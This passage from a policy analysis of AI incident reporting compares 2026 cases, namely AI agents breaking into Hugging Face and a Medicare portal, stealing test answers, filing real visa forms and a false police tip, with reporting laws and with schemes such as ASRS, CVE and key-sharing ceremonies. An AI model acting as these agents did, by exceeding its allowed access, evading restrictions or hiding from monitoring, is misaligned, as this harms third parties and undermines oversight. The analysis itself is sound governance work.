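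The public mailbox caused one of the smaller delays, although it drew much of the criticism. OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it. The e-mail then waited a day and a half, and the news took about eight more days to get from Services Australia to the prime minister's office. A better address might have shortened that last stage. OpenAI's e-mail described a "security vulnerability", so the staff handled it like any other tip and first checked whether the flaw was real. The message would probably have moved faster if OpenAI had phoned a senior official and said that its agent had broken into a government server.

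OpenAI attributed its 29-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company should have given notice with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also accepted that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's e-mail.

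OpenAI's Chris Lehane says in The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency* that some governments prefer a thorough analysis first, while others want to know at once. Singapore has asked for immediate disclosure. OpenAI has promised to contact affected bodies there as soon as it is confident that an incident has occurred, but has not committed to a deadline. OpenAI therefore decides when it is confident, and in the Medicare case that took a month.

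Services Australia was also wary of publicity. Its security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. OpenAI now lets affected organisations choose whether to be named. This is fair to the victims, and it needn't slow a warning, because other operators mostly need to know about the flaw rather than who was affected.

### Visa forms and a false police tip

In October, Anthropic disclosed incidents that involved no break-in. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one in which a model was meant to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found and used the real form on the State Department's website. It filed 20 incomplete applications across May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

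Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, it came across a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip claiming to recall someone who matched the description. Anthropic had instructed it not to log in or enter personal data but had not ruled out submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. A spam filter caught the tip before any investigator read it.

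Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Of the 81 days between the tip and that report, 72 passed before Anthropic knew about it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) quotes the police as calling the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The police had held the evidence throughout, but it looked like any other junk message.

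### Where the time went

The figures in brackets show the time since the previous step.

| Incident | Event | Developer or tester found out | Affected party heard | Public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July (7 days) | Hugging Face detected it itself, by 16 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August (54 days) | 10 September (29 days) | 24 September (14 days) |
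| Irregular's tests, Anthropic | From April | 24 July (12–16 weeks after the first) | 27 July, two of three (3 days) | 30 July (3 days) |
| Irregular's tests, Google | May | Late July (2–3 months) | By 18 September | 18 September (7–8 weeks after Google found out) |
| UK institute's tests | From 25 July | 28 July (3 days at most) | 3 August, to OpenAI as developer (6 days) | 4 August (1 day) |
| Visa applications | May and August | By October | By October | October |
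| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September (72 days) | 7 October (9 days) | 9 October (2 days) |

In most of these cases, the longest delay was in detecting the incident. An exchange can't pass on a report that nobody has written, so it could have shortened these delays only by telling developers what to look for. Because it was public, OpenAI's announcement of 21 July did this for Anthropic.

Searching old logs is also expensive. According to Information Age, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on its review, which covered about 50 petabytes of data and used some 7,000 graphics processors. OpenAI has notified over 100 organisations. Only the developer, or somebody with access to all its logs, could carry out such a search.

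Unwillingness best explains Google's seven weeks of public silence, and excessive caution explains OpenAI's 29 days. Finding the right contact mattered in the cases of the Medicare portal and Anthropic's third victim.

No developer has said that it held back a report because it distrusted the body that would receive it, which suggests that splitting keys would not have sped up any of these notices. This is weak evidence about distrust in general, though, because a company that keeps an incident secret for that reason is unlikely to say so. Distrust may matter more for detailed records than for first notices. Irregular wants companies to agree in advance on a framework for sharing model transcripts, and Anthropic held back most of its transcripts to protect the organisations its models had attacked.

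### What the state laws required

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California's SB 53 gives them 15 days in most cases. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until the beginning of 2027. California's was therefore the only one of the three in force during these incidents.

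None of the 2026 cases clearly meets the definition that the three laws share. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, test the Hugging Face breach against the only category that doesn't require actual harm, which covers a model that deceives its developer. Every part of that category has to apply:

1. **The model used deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls.** OpenAI's agents bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers. But they may have been using every available means without trying to hide anything.
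2. **This did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.** The agents were in a test, but one that was meant to measure hacking skill, so this condition is arguably met.
3. **The incident showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.** This is the hardest to satisfy, because the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often can't tell whether a model was deceptive until somebody investigates, and a report is meant to start that investigation. California's officials said the breach did not meet the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI.

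A broader definition would have had a limited effect. If a 72-hour rule had covered the Medicare breach and OpenAI had discovered the breach on 12 August, it would have had to report it by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. But the report would have gone to a US state agency, and Services Australia would have heard only if that agency had passed it on. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery, because the deadline starts when the developer finds out.

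The laws also require little. Arnold and Llerena say that a report needs hardly more than the date and a short summary, from which another developer could not learn how to avoid the same failure.

### Article 55 and the EU's investigation

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach. The AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta.

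OpenAI may not have had to report at all, because the breach arguably caused none of the harms in the Act's definition, which also include violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. The investigation may help settle how much a developer has to report, which matters to other developers as much as the definition does.

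Australia has no equivalent duty yet. Its government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome it.

### The American practices of 16 October

After Anthropic's October disclosures, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately. Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires this. Hoefer reports that the task force has asked Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to work out how developers should report breaches, hacks and other incidents to the federal government.

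On 16 October, NIST published voluntary practices with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The practices cover agents in training and evaluation, where all the 2026 cases with a known setting took place. The agencies recommend that developers preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, notify affected parties, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before they restart.

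The practices also introduce the "control incident". Hoefer explains this as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator had set on the task or on human oversight. An event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker directed the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

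This definition fits the 2026 cases much better than the state laws do. OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed environment to reach Hugging Face. The Medicare agent got around a refusal of access, and Hoefer thinks the visa applications look a lot like control incidents too. Irregular's tests are harder to classify. Anthropic had told its models to attack, and the internet connection was open by mistake, so the models had no barrier to break through. Anthropic regards those incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. The false police tip is also a doubtful case, because the instructions had not forbidden form submissions. A company that reported only clear control incidents would leave out both cases, though both are worth learning from.

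### Many copies and few lessons

By early 2027, one serious incident at an American developer could fall under several of these regimes at once.

| Regime | Status in late 2026 | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | State |
| New York, RAISE Act | Starts in 2027 | Same definition | 72 hours | State |
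| Illinois, SB 315 | Starts in 2027 | Same definition | 72 hours | State |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force | Serious incident | Without undue delay | EU AI Office |
| US practices of 16 October | Voluntary | Control incident or near miss | Voluntary | NIST, NSA and CISA |
| Super Intelligence Force | Under design | Breaches, hacks and other incidents | "Immediately" | Federal officials |

Each recipient would be a custodian with a readable copy. If six recipients each had the 5% yearly risk of compromise assumed earlier for a key holder, and these risks were independent, the chance that at least one of them leaked the report within a year would be 26%, compared with 5% for a single custodian.

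In return, the developer gets some protection against loss and delay. If California's agency loses a report, New York's may still have it. But several copies protect against withholding only if the recipients are allowed to send out warnings and have a reason to. GovAI points out that the EU's regime doesn't require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry. Some state laws restrict what officials can pass on from companies' assessments of their internal use of AI. Arnold and Llerena find this confusing, because the federal government may need that information most. The EU is more flexible on paper, since Article 78(5) allows information to go to other countries that have signed confidentiality agreements.

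*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* treats what happens after a report is filed as one of seven basic choices in designing a reporting system. Legislators have so far focused more on triggers and deadlines. The resulting system is centralised in that each recipient can read its reports in full, but the reports are divided among recipients, so there may be nobody with enough of them to find a pattern.

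A common record would reduce the duplication. Eurasia Review's article proposes a short one that gives the agent's task and tools, what it did beyond the task, how people detected and contained it, whom it affected and under what conditions testing resumed. The record would separate observed behaviour from guesses about the agent's intentions. A developer could send the same record to all six recipients and keep the logs. This wouldn't make anyone pass on the lessons, but it would make reports from different places comparable if they did.

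### GovAI's proposals

In its September 2026 brief, written by Zaheed Kara, GovAI recommends seven changes to the state and EU regimes:

1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to tell whose agent was responsible.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
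6. Try out safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan their repairs, check that they carry them out, and make sure the lessons reach the rest of the industry.

The first two would bring most of the 2026 cases within the law's scope. The fourth might have shortened the gap between Hugging Face's discovery of the attack and OpenAI's. If agents carried some identifying mark, a victim could go straight to the developer. But an agent trying to avoid notice might remove the mark, so investigators would still need the developer's logs.

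Preserving data matters because developers took so long to find these incidents. OpenAI could reconstruct the June breach in August only because it had kept the records. A developer that deleted its test logs after 30 days would have had no logs of the breach left by then.

The seventh proposal comes closest to what an exchange is for. One example of a lesson comes from a later assessment, in which Anthropic simulated the scenario where Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public library. Two newer models took harmful actions much less often, but still at rates the company called concerning. Other developers could run the same test if they had the scenario, and they would not need the victim's name or Anthropic's internal e-mails.

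None of the seven directly requires developers to monitor their agents during tests, although an independent investigator might well recommend it. Judging by the British institute's three days, monitoring could save more time than a shorter deadline.

### When the report becomes evidence

A candid report explains what failed, when the company noticed and what its engineers knew. Hoefer observes that this information helps anyone trying to prevent the next incident but could help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor just as much.

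The developers have reason to worry about legal action. A non-profit group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI says the case is "completely without merit". Australia is examining whether the Medicare breach was a crime. American criminal law seems to pose less risk, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intentional access, and Fischer and Presta doubt that anyone clearly responsible can be identified when an agent acts by itself.

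Reports to a government may not stay confidential either. ABC News obtained OpenAI's e-mail to Services Australia, and a senator's request led the minister to release related correspondence. Any mistakes the company had admitted in that e-mail would have reached the press.

Arnold and Llerena expect that, as long as reporting remains almost entirely voluntary, companies that say more may also attract more trouble. OpenAI notified the AI Office and now faces an investigation into whether it said enough. The investigation could push other developers to report more fully, or lead their lawyers to argue that an incident falls outside the definition and needs no report.

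A safe harbour would limit how authorities or courts could use a report against the company that filed it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) had already proposed one for reluctant developers. It also suggested that those joining a voluntary scheme pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. The deposit would give a company some reason to keep reporting, but somebody would have to judge its good faith, which would require knowing what it had left out.

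The main objection to a safe harbour is that victims could lose evidence they need. If protection covered every fact in a report, a developer could shelter its worst mistakes by reporting them first. A narrower rule could keep the report out of court but let a victim demand the original logs and e-mails. Filing would then make the developer no worse off than staying silent, although it might still lose the case because of the logs. An American safe harbour also wouldn't bind an Australian prosecutor or the EU's AI Office.

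Reporting in stages removes some of the conflict. Arnold and Llerena suggest that the developer send a simple notice first and a full account after dealing with the incident. In August, Services Australia needed to know that an agent had entered its portal, when, and through which flaw. OpenAI could have said this in a few lines. It could have waited until the full account to explain why its monitoring had missed the breach for 54 days, and only that account would have needed a safe harbour.

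## Observation: the record of central custodians in other industries

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is probably the best argument for letting one trusted body read every report. It grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514, which hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington on 1 December 1974, killing everyone aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *ASRS*. United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn those at other airlines.

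### Why the regulator does not hold the reports

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American pilots and can fine them, started a reporting scheme in spring 1975. It promised not to use the reports against the people who sent them. William Reynard, who directed the system that replaced it, recalls in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that pilots and others still had misgivings about reporting their mistakes to the regulator. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research and has no power to punish pilots, to take over. NASA's system opened on 15 April 1976.

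Reynard gives no figures for the first scheme, so it is hard to tell how much difference the new custodian made. NASA's system received about 400 reports a month early on. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, and the total has passed 2.3 million, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

The FAA still pays for the system, but NASA (2016) says it funds the director's position itself to protect the system's independence. A committee of aviation industry and government representatives advises NASA on how to run the system. The FAA can't ask for a pilot's name, though it could presumably weaken the system by cutting its budget.

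### From the form to the alert

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describe what happens to a report:

1. The reporter describes the event on a form. A strip at the top holds the reporter's name and contact details.
2. NASA staff look for crimes and accidents, which the system doesn't cover. They send reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates them. These reports keep their names.
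3. Two analysts screen each report within five working days and pick out anything urgent.
4. If something is unclear, an analyst can phone the reporter.
5. NASA removes identifying details and returns the strip, stamped with the date, as proof that the person filed a report. It keeps no copy of the strip.
6. Analysts combine reports about the same event and code the most useful ones for a public database. NASA then destroys the originals.

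The phone call partly solves a problem from the invented incident, where the intermediary couldn't question Developer A after deleting its name. NASA asks its questions before deleting the reporter's name, but it still can't go back to the reporter if a similar event happens a year later.

The FAA says that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. The FAA is NASA's partner in the programme, so this isn't an independent audit, but the system's design makes the claim easier to believe. A thief could steal names only from reports that NASA was still processing. If processing took two weeks on average, a theft at the current reporting rate would expose at most about 5,000 of the more than two million reports NASA has received.

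However, most reporters have already told an airline. NASA's *Supporting Statement* for 2025 projects up to 126,000 aviation reports a year, about 85% of them forwarded by airlines from their own reporting schemes. NASA's promise covers only its own copy of a report. NASA warns that an airline running a scheme may be tempted to suppress a report that makes it look bad, which would prevent other airlines from learning from it.

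When analysts find a hazard, they send an alert, with names removed, to an organisation that can fix it. They send an alert bulletin for urgent hazards and a "For Your Information" notice for lesser ones. NASA also discusses selected alerts with the FAA in a monthly call. In 2023, for example, analysts sent a notice that a pilots' chart and a controllers' chart showed different directions for the same holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. The FAA replied that it should have the charts corrected by 5 October.

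NASA has issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Aviation analysts sort through a very large number of minor reports, which is relevant to the Frontier Model Forum's worry that mandatory reports of near misses would bury the serious ones. Reynard's staff learned not to dismiss any report as trivial, because several dull reports together can point to a real problem. Processing the reports is also fairly cheap, at about $3 million a year under contract, or roughly $24 per report.

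NASA can't make anyone act on an alert. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. In its final report, the NTSB blamed the FAA partly for failing to review helicopter routes and the data it already had, according to WTOP News' *Chain of errors led to deadly midair collision near Washington, DC* (2026). The criticism concerned the FAA's data in general rather than an ASRS alert, but an AI exchange could likewise send out good warnings that recipients fail to act on.

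### What the reporter gets in return

Reporters receive two kinds of protection, which Reynard calls use immunity and transactional immunity. Use immunity means that the FAA will not use a report, or anything derived from it, to punish anyone. Transactional immunity protects the person who filed. If the FAA learns about the violation from another source, it may still record a finding against the pilot, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

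- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the pilot was unqualified;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years;
- the pilot filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The original waiver of penalties was broader, but the FAA tightened it in July 1979 after a dispute over whether reporters needed a waiver at all. Reynard thinks the lenient version would eventually have ended the programme, because the FAA also had to enforce its rules. He thinks a reporting system might work without waiving penalties, but can't work without use immunity.

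A safe harbour that covered an AI developer's report but not its logs would resemble use immunity. Pilots' reports cause less conflict because most aviation incidents harm nobody, so nobody has grounds to sue. When an AI agent breaks into a company's servers, the company is harmed, and a regulator's promise to the developer would not stop the company from suing.

The ten-day limit would also be hard for AI developers to meet. OpenAI's 29-day delay in reporting the Medicare breach would have been far too long to qualify. The phrase "should have known" would make the 54 days before OpenAI found the breach harder to judge. A developer might lose its protection if it monitored its agents poorly, which would give it a reason to monitor them better.

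### What voluntary reports cannot measure

The number of incident reports can change for reasons other than safety. NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a 39% drop, as the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. The number can also rise without any change in danger. Reports of pilots using the wrong runway jumped in 2006 after a fatal accident of that kind in Kentucky, according to *Aviation Safety* (2009), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

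Nobody knows how many similar events go unreported, so the reports can't show how often something happens. The FAA advises against using them for trends but says they are good for finding hazards that deserve a closer look. Fewer than 20% of the reports enter the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*, and NASA's analysts choose the ones they find interesting, so the database is even less representative than the full set of reports.

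NASA doesn't check whether the reports are true either, as it explains in *ASRS Database Online*. Even experienced pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence, as flight recorders show. A pilot may also write a flattering account to reduce blame.

NASA tried to fill this gap with a survey. From 2001 to 2004, interviewers phoned a random sample of airline pilots and asked how many bird strikes, engine failures and other events they had experienced recently. A random sample can produce a rate, which voluntary reports can't. The GAO judged the survey well designed, but the steps that protected pilots' privacy complicated the analysis. If two pilots on the same flight both mentioned an engine failure, for example, the analysts couldn't easily tell whether one engine had failed or two. The outside experts convened to assess the data never saw the raw answers, and nobody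 analysed them fully. NASA handed a web version to a pilots' union in 2007, and the union had no plans to keep running the survey as designed.

An AI evaluator could get a rate in the same way, by checking a random sample of each developer's test runs. The sample would have to be large. Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one.

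### One catalogue and one contract

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme (CVE) gives each publicly known software flaw a number, so people can tell when they are discussing the same one. AI developers have no such system for new flaws in their models. Many organisations assign CVE numbers, but a single non-profit contractor, MITRE, runs the programme, and the US government pays for it through its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

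In April 2025, that arrangement nearly failed. The $57.8 million contract was due to expire on 16 April, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension*. CISA used an option to extend it on 15 April. Computer Weekly reports that the agreement came late that day and that word of it began to spread only the next morning. Services never stopped, but users learned that the worldwide programme depended on one agency renewing a single contract.

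A split key would not have helped, because the records are public and anybody can copy them. Users risked losing the supply of new numbers and corrections. Dividing the work among many numbering organisations had not removed that risk, because they all relied on the same contractor and the same source of money.

Several changes followed, none of which has clearly solved the problem:

- On 16 April 2025, some members of CVE's board launched a non-profit foundation so that the programme could continue without federal money. SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that its role was unclear once CISA had renewed the contract.
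- The extension lasted 11 months. CISA then said it would keep funding MITRE, but the programme's own board could not see the terms of the new contract, according to ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa*.
- In June 2026, supporters in Congress planned to write CISA's role into law through the annual defence bill, as reported by DiMolfetta (2026), in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*. By August, officials were warning that rigid rules could make it harder for the programme to adapt, according to DiMolfetta's *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026).
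- In September 2026, CISA published a plan for better records, covering governance, participation, data systems and the content of the records themselves. It sets no deadlines, according to IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*.

A law would make it harder for CISA to drop the programme by accident, but it would also tie the programme more closely to one government. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that experts also criticise the September plan for leaving out software identifiers, the labels that show which product a flaw affects, and criticise CISA for not releasing the baseline figures needed to measure any improvement.

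The workload is growing quickly. IT Pro reported more than 67,000 new records by mid-September 2026 and a forecast of 96,000 for the year, partly because AI tools find so many flaws. Some flaws get a number almost immediately, while others wait weeks or months, depending on who assigns and publishes the number. An exchange with several entry points could also have uneven delays.

### A break-in at the cybersecurity agency

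CISA has also been a custodian of confidential records. Chemical plants had to use its online system, the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, to report which dangerous substances they held and how they protected them. From 23 to 26 January 2024, an intruder had access to that system through an Ivanti remote-access device. On 19 January, CISA had ordered other federal agencies to protect their Ivanti devices.

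The intruder could have reached plants' chemical inventories, vulnerability assessments and security plans, as well as personal details of people the plants had submitted for terrorism checks. CISA found no evidence that anyone had taken data. It said that the files were encrypted and that an intruder with that kind of access could not reach the keys. If so, keeping the keys away from the exposed device gave much of the protection an exchange would want from a split key, although CISA could still read everything.

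CISA noticed the intrusion within days and took the system offline, but it did not formally notify those affected until June. Holding less personal data usually protects people, but CISA lacked contact details for the people whose information the plants had submitted, so it could not warn them directly and asked the plants to do so.

CISA still had the files at the time of the break-in, six months after the law that required the plants to send them had expired in July 2023. NASA destroys each original report after processing it, so a comparable break-in there would expose far less. An AI exchange could set a date for destroying detailed records, but the date would have to leave enough time for investigations.

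### A member suspected of leaking

Microsoft runs a programme that gives selected security companies details of flaws in its software shortly before it releases the fixes. The companies use the time to prepare defences for their customers. Everyone in the programme agrees to keep the details secret.

In July 2025, attackers began exploiting flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. Microsoft traced the first attempts to 7 July, one day before it released its first fixes, and said that groups linked to the Chinese state were among the attackers. Because of the timing, some people suspected that a member of the programme had passed on the early warning. Nobody has publicly proved this, and attackers may have worked out the flaws separately, since a researcher had demonstrated them at a hacking contest in Berlin in May.

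The following month, Microsoft stopped giving working examples of attacks to companies in countries that require them to report flaws to their governments, including China. Those companies now get a general description when the fix comes out. This limits what members can leak when their own law compels them to report, but it also leaves their customers less protected.

The danger of a leak grows with the number of recipients, as it does when several regulators each hold a copy of a report. Encryption doesn't help because every member has to read the warning to use it. Sending each company a slightly different version would help identify a leaker, but only after the damage was done.

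### MISP: every organisation runs its own server

MISP is free software that lets organisations share signs of cyberattacks without a central body. Each organisation can run its own server and connect it to servers it trusts. A typical entry describes an attack and lists its traces, such as network addresses and the hashes of malicious files. MISP began in the Belgian military in 2011, and Luxembourg's computer incident response centre now leads its development.

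The organisation that creates an entry chooses how widely to share it. It can keep the entry to itself, share it with everyone on its own server or with a named group, share it with connected servers, or let it spread without limit. If it chooses connected servers, each receiving server automatically narrows the setting so the entry goes no further.

In the invented incident, A could use this to send the first page of its report to B and C while keeping the logs on its own server. The exchange would not depend on a contract with a single agency, and a break-in at B would expose only what B had received. But the sharing settings work only if the recipients respect them.

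Quality control also falls to each member. MISP compares new entries with old ones and shows matches, and members can report that they have seen the same trace. MISP also has lists of well-known harmless addresses, which catch a common mistake. If a member accidentally shares the address of a popular public service and the others block it automatically, they may cut off their own staff from that service. Nobody has to investigate an entry before it goes out, so false entries can spread as fast as true ones.

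Nobody can publish a total volume figure comparable to NASA's because an organisation can run a private server without telling anyone. Better figures exist for Automated Indicator Sharing, a central service that CISA runs for the same kind of data. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through it fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency stopped contributing over security concerns. An earlier report by the same office criticised the service for sending out indicators with too little context to act on. A central hub can therefore hold millions of entries and still depend heavily on one contributor, and the number of entries is a poor measure of how useful they are.

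### When everyone can guess the sender

NASA received 4,695 reports from airline and air taxi pilots in February 2026. Once NASA removes the names of the pilot and the airline, a report about a misread chart could have come from any of thousands of people. Even so, until 1995 NASA also removed the make and model of the aircraft, which withheld details that would have helped other pilots.

Six frontier developers can't stay anonymous in the same way. In August 2026, a report with no detail except that an outside testing firm had left its internet connection open would have matched at least four of them. Adding the month and how the model got in might have narrowed it to one. Journalists and competitors would try to identify the developer, and competitors know a good deal about each other's products.

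In a first warning, developers could omit which model was involved, how they had trained it and what the monitoring missed. The full account has to include these details because an investigator needs them. Deleting the developer's name from the full account therefore offers little protection, and the developer would have to rely on a legal limit on how others may use the account.

ASRS also protects people rather than companies. NASA says its reports come from individuals, not businesses, so a pilot can describe a mistake without asking the airline's lawyers. An AI exchange could accept reports from individual engineers too. Large developers have thousands of employees, so outsiders who guessed the company still wouldn't know who wrote the report. Colleagues might know, because few people work on any one test. The engineer would therefore need protection from dismissal as well as from the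 regulator.

NASA's much smaller scheme for railways does offer that. The Federal Railroad Administration's agreements with individual rail companies protect reporters against fines, loss of their certificates and action by their employers. NASA expects about 4,000 reports a year, and the contract costs about as much as the aviation one, so each report costs $750 instead of $24. An AI exchange would probably receive even fewer reports, each with far longer logs. It couldn't expect aviation's low cost per report, and its analysts would have far fewer reports in which to find a pattern.

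## Observation: split keys in service

No AI exchange is known to require a quorum to open its records, but other organisations have divided control of important keys for years. Three have had public mishaps: ICANN, which coordinates the internet's names and addresses; the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a scholarly society for cryptographers; and Sky Mavis, the company behind the online game Axie Infinity. Successful schemes rarely make the news, so these cases can show how divided control fails but not how often.

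### The internet's root key

The domain name system turns names such as example.org into network addresses. Operators can sign the answers to stop attackers from forging them, and computers check each signature against a key one level higher up. The chain of checks ends at the root key, a single key for the top of the system.

ICANN keeps the root key in hardware security modules, devices built to sign with a key without releasing it. The modules sit in safes at two sites, El Segundo, California, and a full replica in Culpeper, Virginia. Each site has seven outside volunteers from different countries, called Trusted Community Representatives, and a module can sign only after any three of them supply their smart cards. The cards stay on site in safe deposit boxes, and the representatives take home the keys to the boxes.

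Some of them normally meet at one of the sites every three months for a ceremony. According to Vumetric's *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe* (2020), only named people may take part, and they pass fingerprint and retinal scans to enter. They use the cards to activate the module, then seal everything and return it to the safes a few hours later. ICANN publishes the script and streams the ceremony live.

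This arrangement differs from the threshold decryption that an exchange could use. The root key exists whole inside each module, and the representatives share only the power to switch the module on. ICANN's staff could drill into the boxes and take the cards, though it would be hard to do so unnoticed. The arrangement therefore relies on locks and witnesses as well as cryptography.

The 40th ceremony was due to start in El Segundo at 21:00 UTC on 12 February 2020. The day before, staff doing routine maintenance found a fault that locked them out of one of the safes (Davies, 2020, *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*). The fault did not endanger the contents, according to *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020), a notice from IANA, the part of ICANN that runs the ceremonies. Staff discussed the options with the representatives and booked a repair for 14 February, but it overran. Late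 the next day, they had the safe open and were fitting a new lock. Davies set the start for midnight UTC, just over three days late (Davies, 2020, *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC*).

The delay harmed nobody. Each ceremony prepares signatures a quarter in advance, so the existing signatures would have lasted until the end of March. If the repair had failed, ICANN could have moved the ceremony to Culpeper.

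The pandemic caused a more serious problem two months later, because the representatives could not travel. Without a ceremony, signature checks would have started failing in July, according to Domain Incite, and networks that run these checks might have lost access to signed sites. The Register (2020) reports that ICANN considered drilling open three deposit boxes. Instead, four representatives sent their box keys to ICANN's staff, who stood in for them at the April ceremony, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony*. The staff produced signatures to cover nine months instead of three, so that they would not have to repeat this arrangement soon.

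For that ceremony, the staff of one organisation controlled the building, the modules, the cards and the keys to the boxes. The threshold no longer protected the root key from them, and outsiders had to rely on ICANN's openness about what it was doing. This was a reasonable response to an emergency, but it shows how quickly a group of independent holders can become one custodian when travel stops. An exchange could avoid this problem by letting its holders work remotely, since they only need to send partial decryptions.

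### An election that nobody could count

The IACR held an election in 2025 to fill seven posts. Members voted through Helios, an open-source system that encrypts each vote in the voter's browser. The three members of the election committee, Francisco Rodríguez-Henríquez, Dario Fiore and Moti Yung, each held a key share, and all three had to help decrypt the result. According to the IACR's announcement, which Gutmann (2025) reposted in *When your security is too secure*, this was to prevent any two of them from working out the result or reading individual votes without the third.

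Voting closed on 16 November. Two of the trustees supplied their parts of the decryption, but Yung had permanently lost his private key. According to Turner in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*, the IACR called this an honest mistake, cancelled the election and scheduled a new one from 21 November to 20 December, with the same voters and candidates. The lost key therefore delayed the result by about five weeks.

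For the new vote, the IACR required only two of the three trustees and promised them clearer written procedures. Yung resigned as a trustee, and Michel Abdalla, the association's president, replaced him. According to heise online's *WTF*, the cryptographers had apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. If each trustee has a 5% chance of being unavailable, as assumed earlier for key holders, requiring two instead of three cuts the chance of failure from 14% to 0.7%, but it also lets any two trustees read the votes.

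Anyone could see from the election page which trustee had not supplied his part, but not why. Nobody has suggested that Yung's loss was deliberate, but a key holder in an AI exchange might claim to have lost a share to keep an embarrassing report closed, and the other holders could not disprove the claim. A lower threshold helps here too, because the group can carry on without deciding whether to believe the holder.

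The IACR could repeat its election because the voters still knew how they wanted to vote. An exchange that lost its key could ask developers to file their reports again, but some would have deleted the logs, and others might not want to. It couldn't ask anonymous reporters unless it had kept a way to contact them.

### The Ronin theft

Sky Mavis built a blockchain called Ronin for Axie Infinity, along with a bridge that let players move money between Ronin and the much larger Ethereum network. Nine computers, called validators, controlled the bridge, and five of them had to sign before it would release any money.

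On 23 March 2022, attackers withdrew 173,600 ether, Ethereum's currency, and 25.5 million USDC, a currency pegged to the dollar. Fortune (2022) put the loss at around $622 million. The FBI later attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, hackers based in North Korea. Ronin's *Back to Building* explains how they got five signatures:

1. They compromised a Sky Mavis employee through targeted phishing and used that person's access to enter the company's systems.
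2. Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators, so this break-in gave them four signatures.
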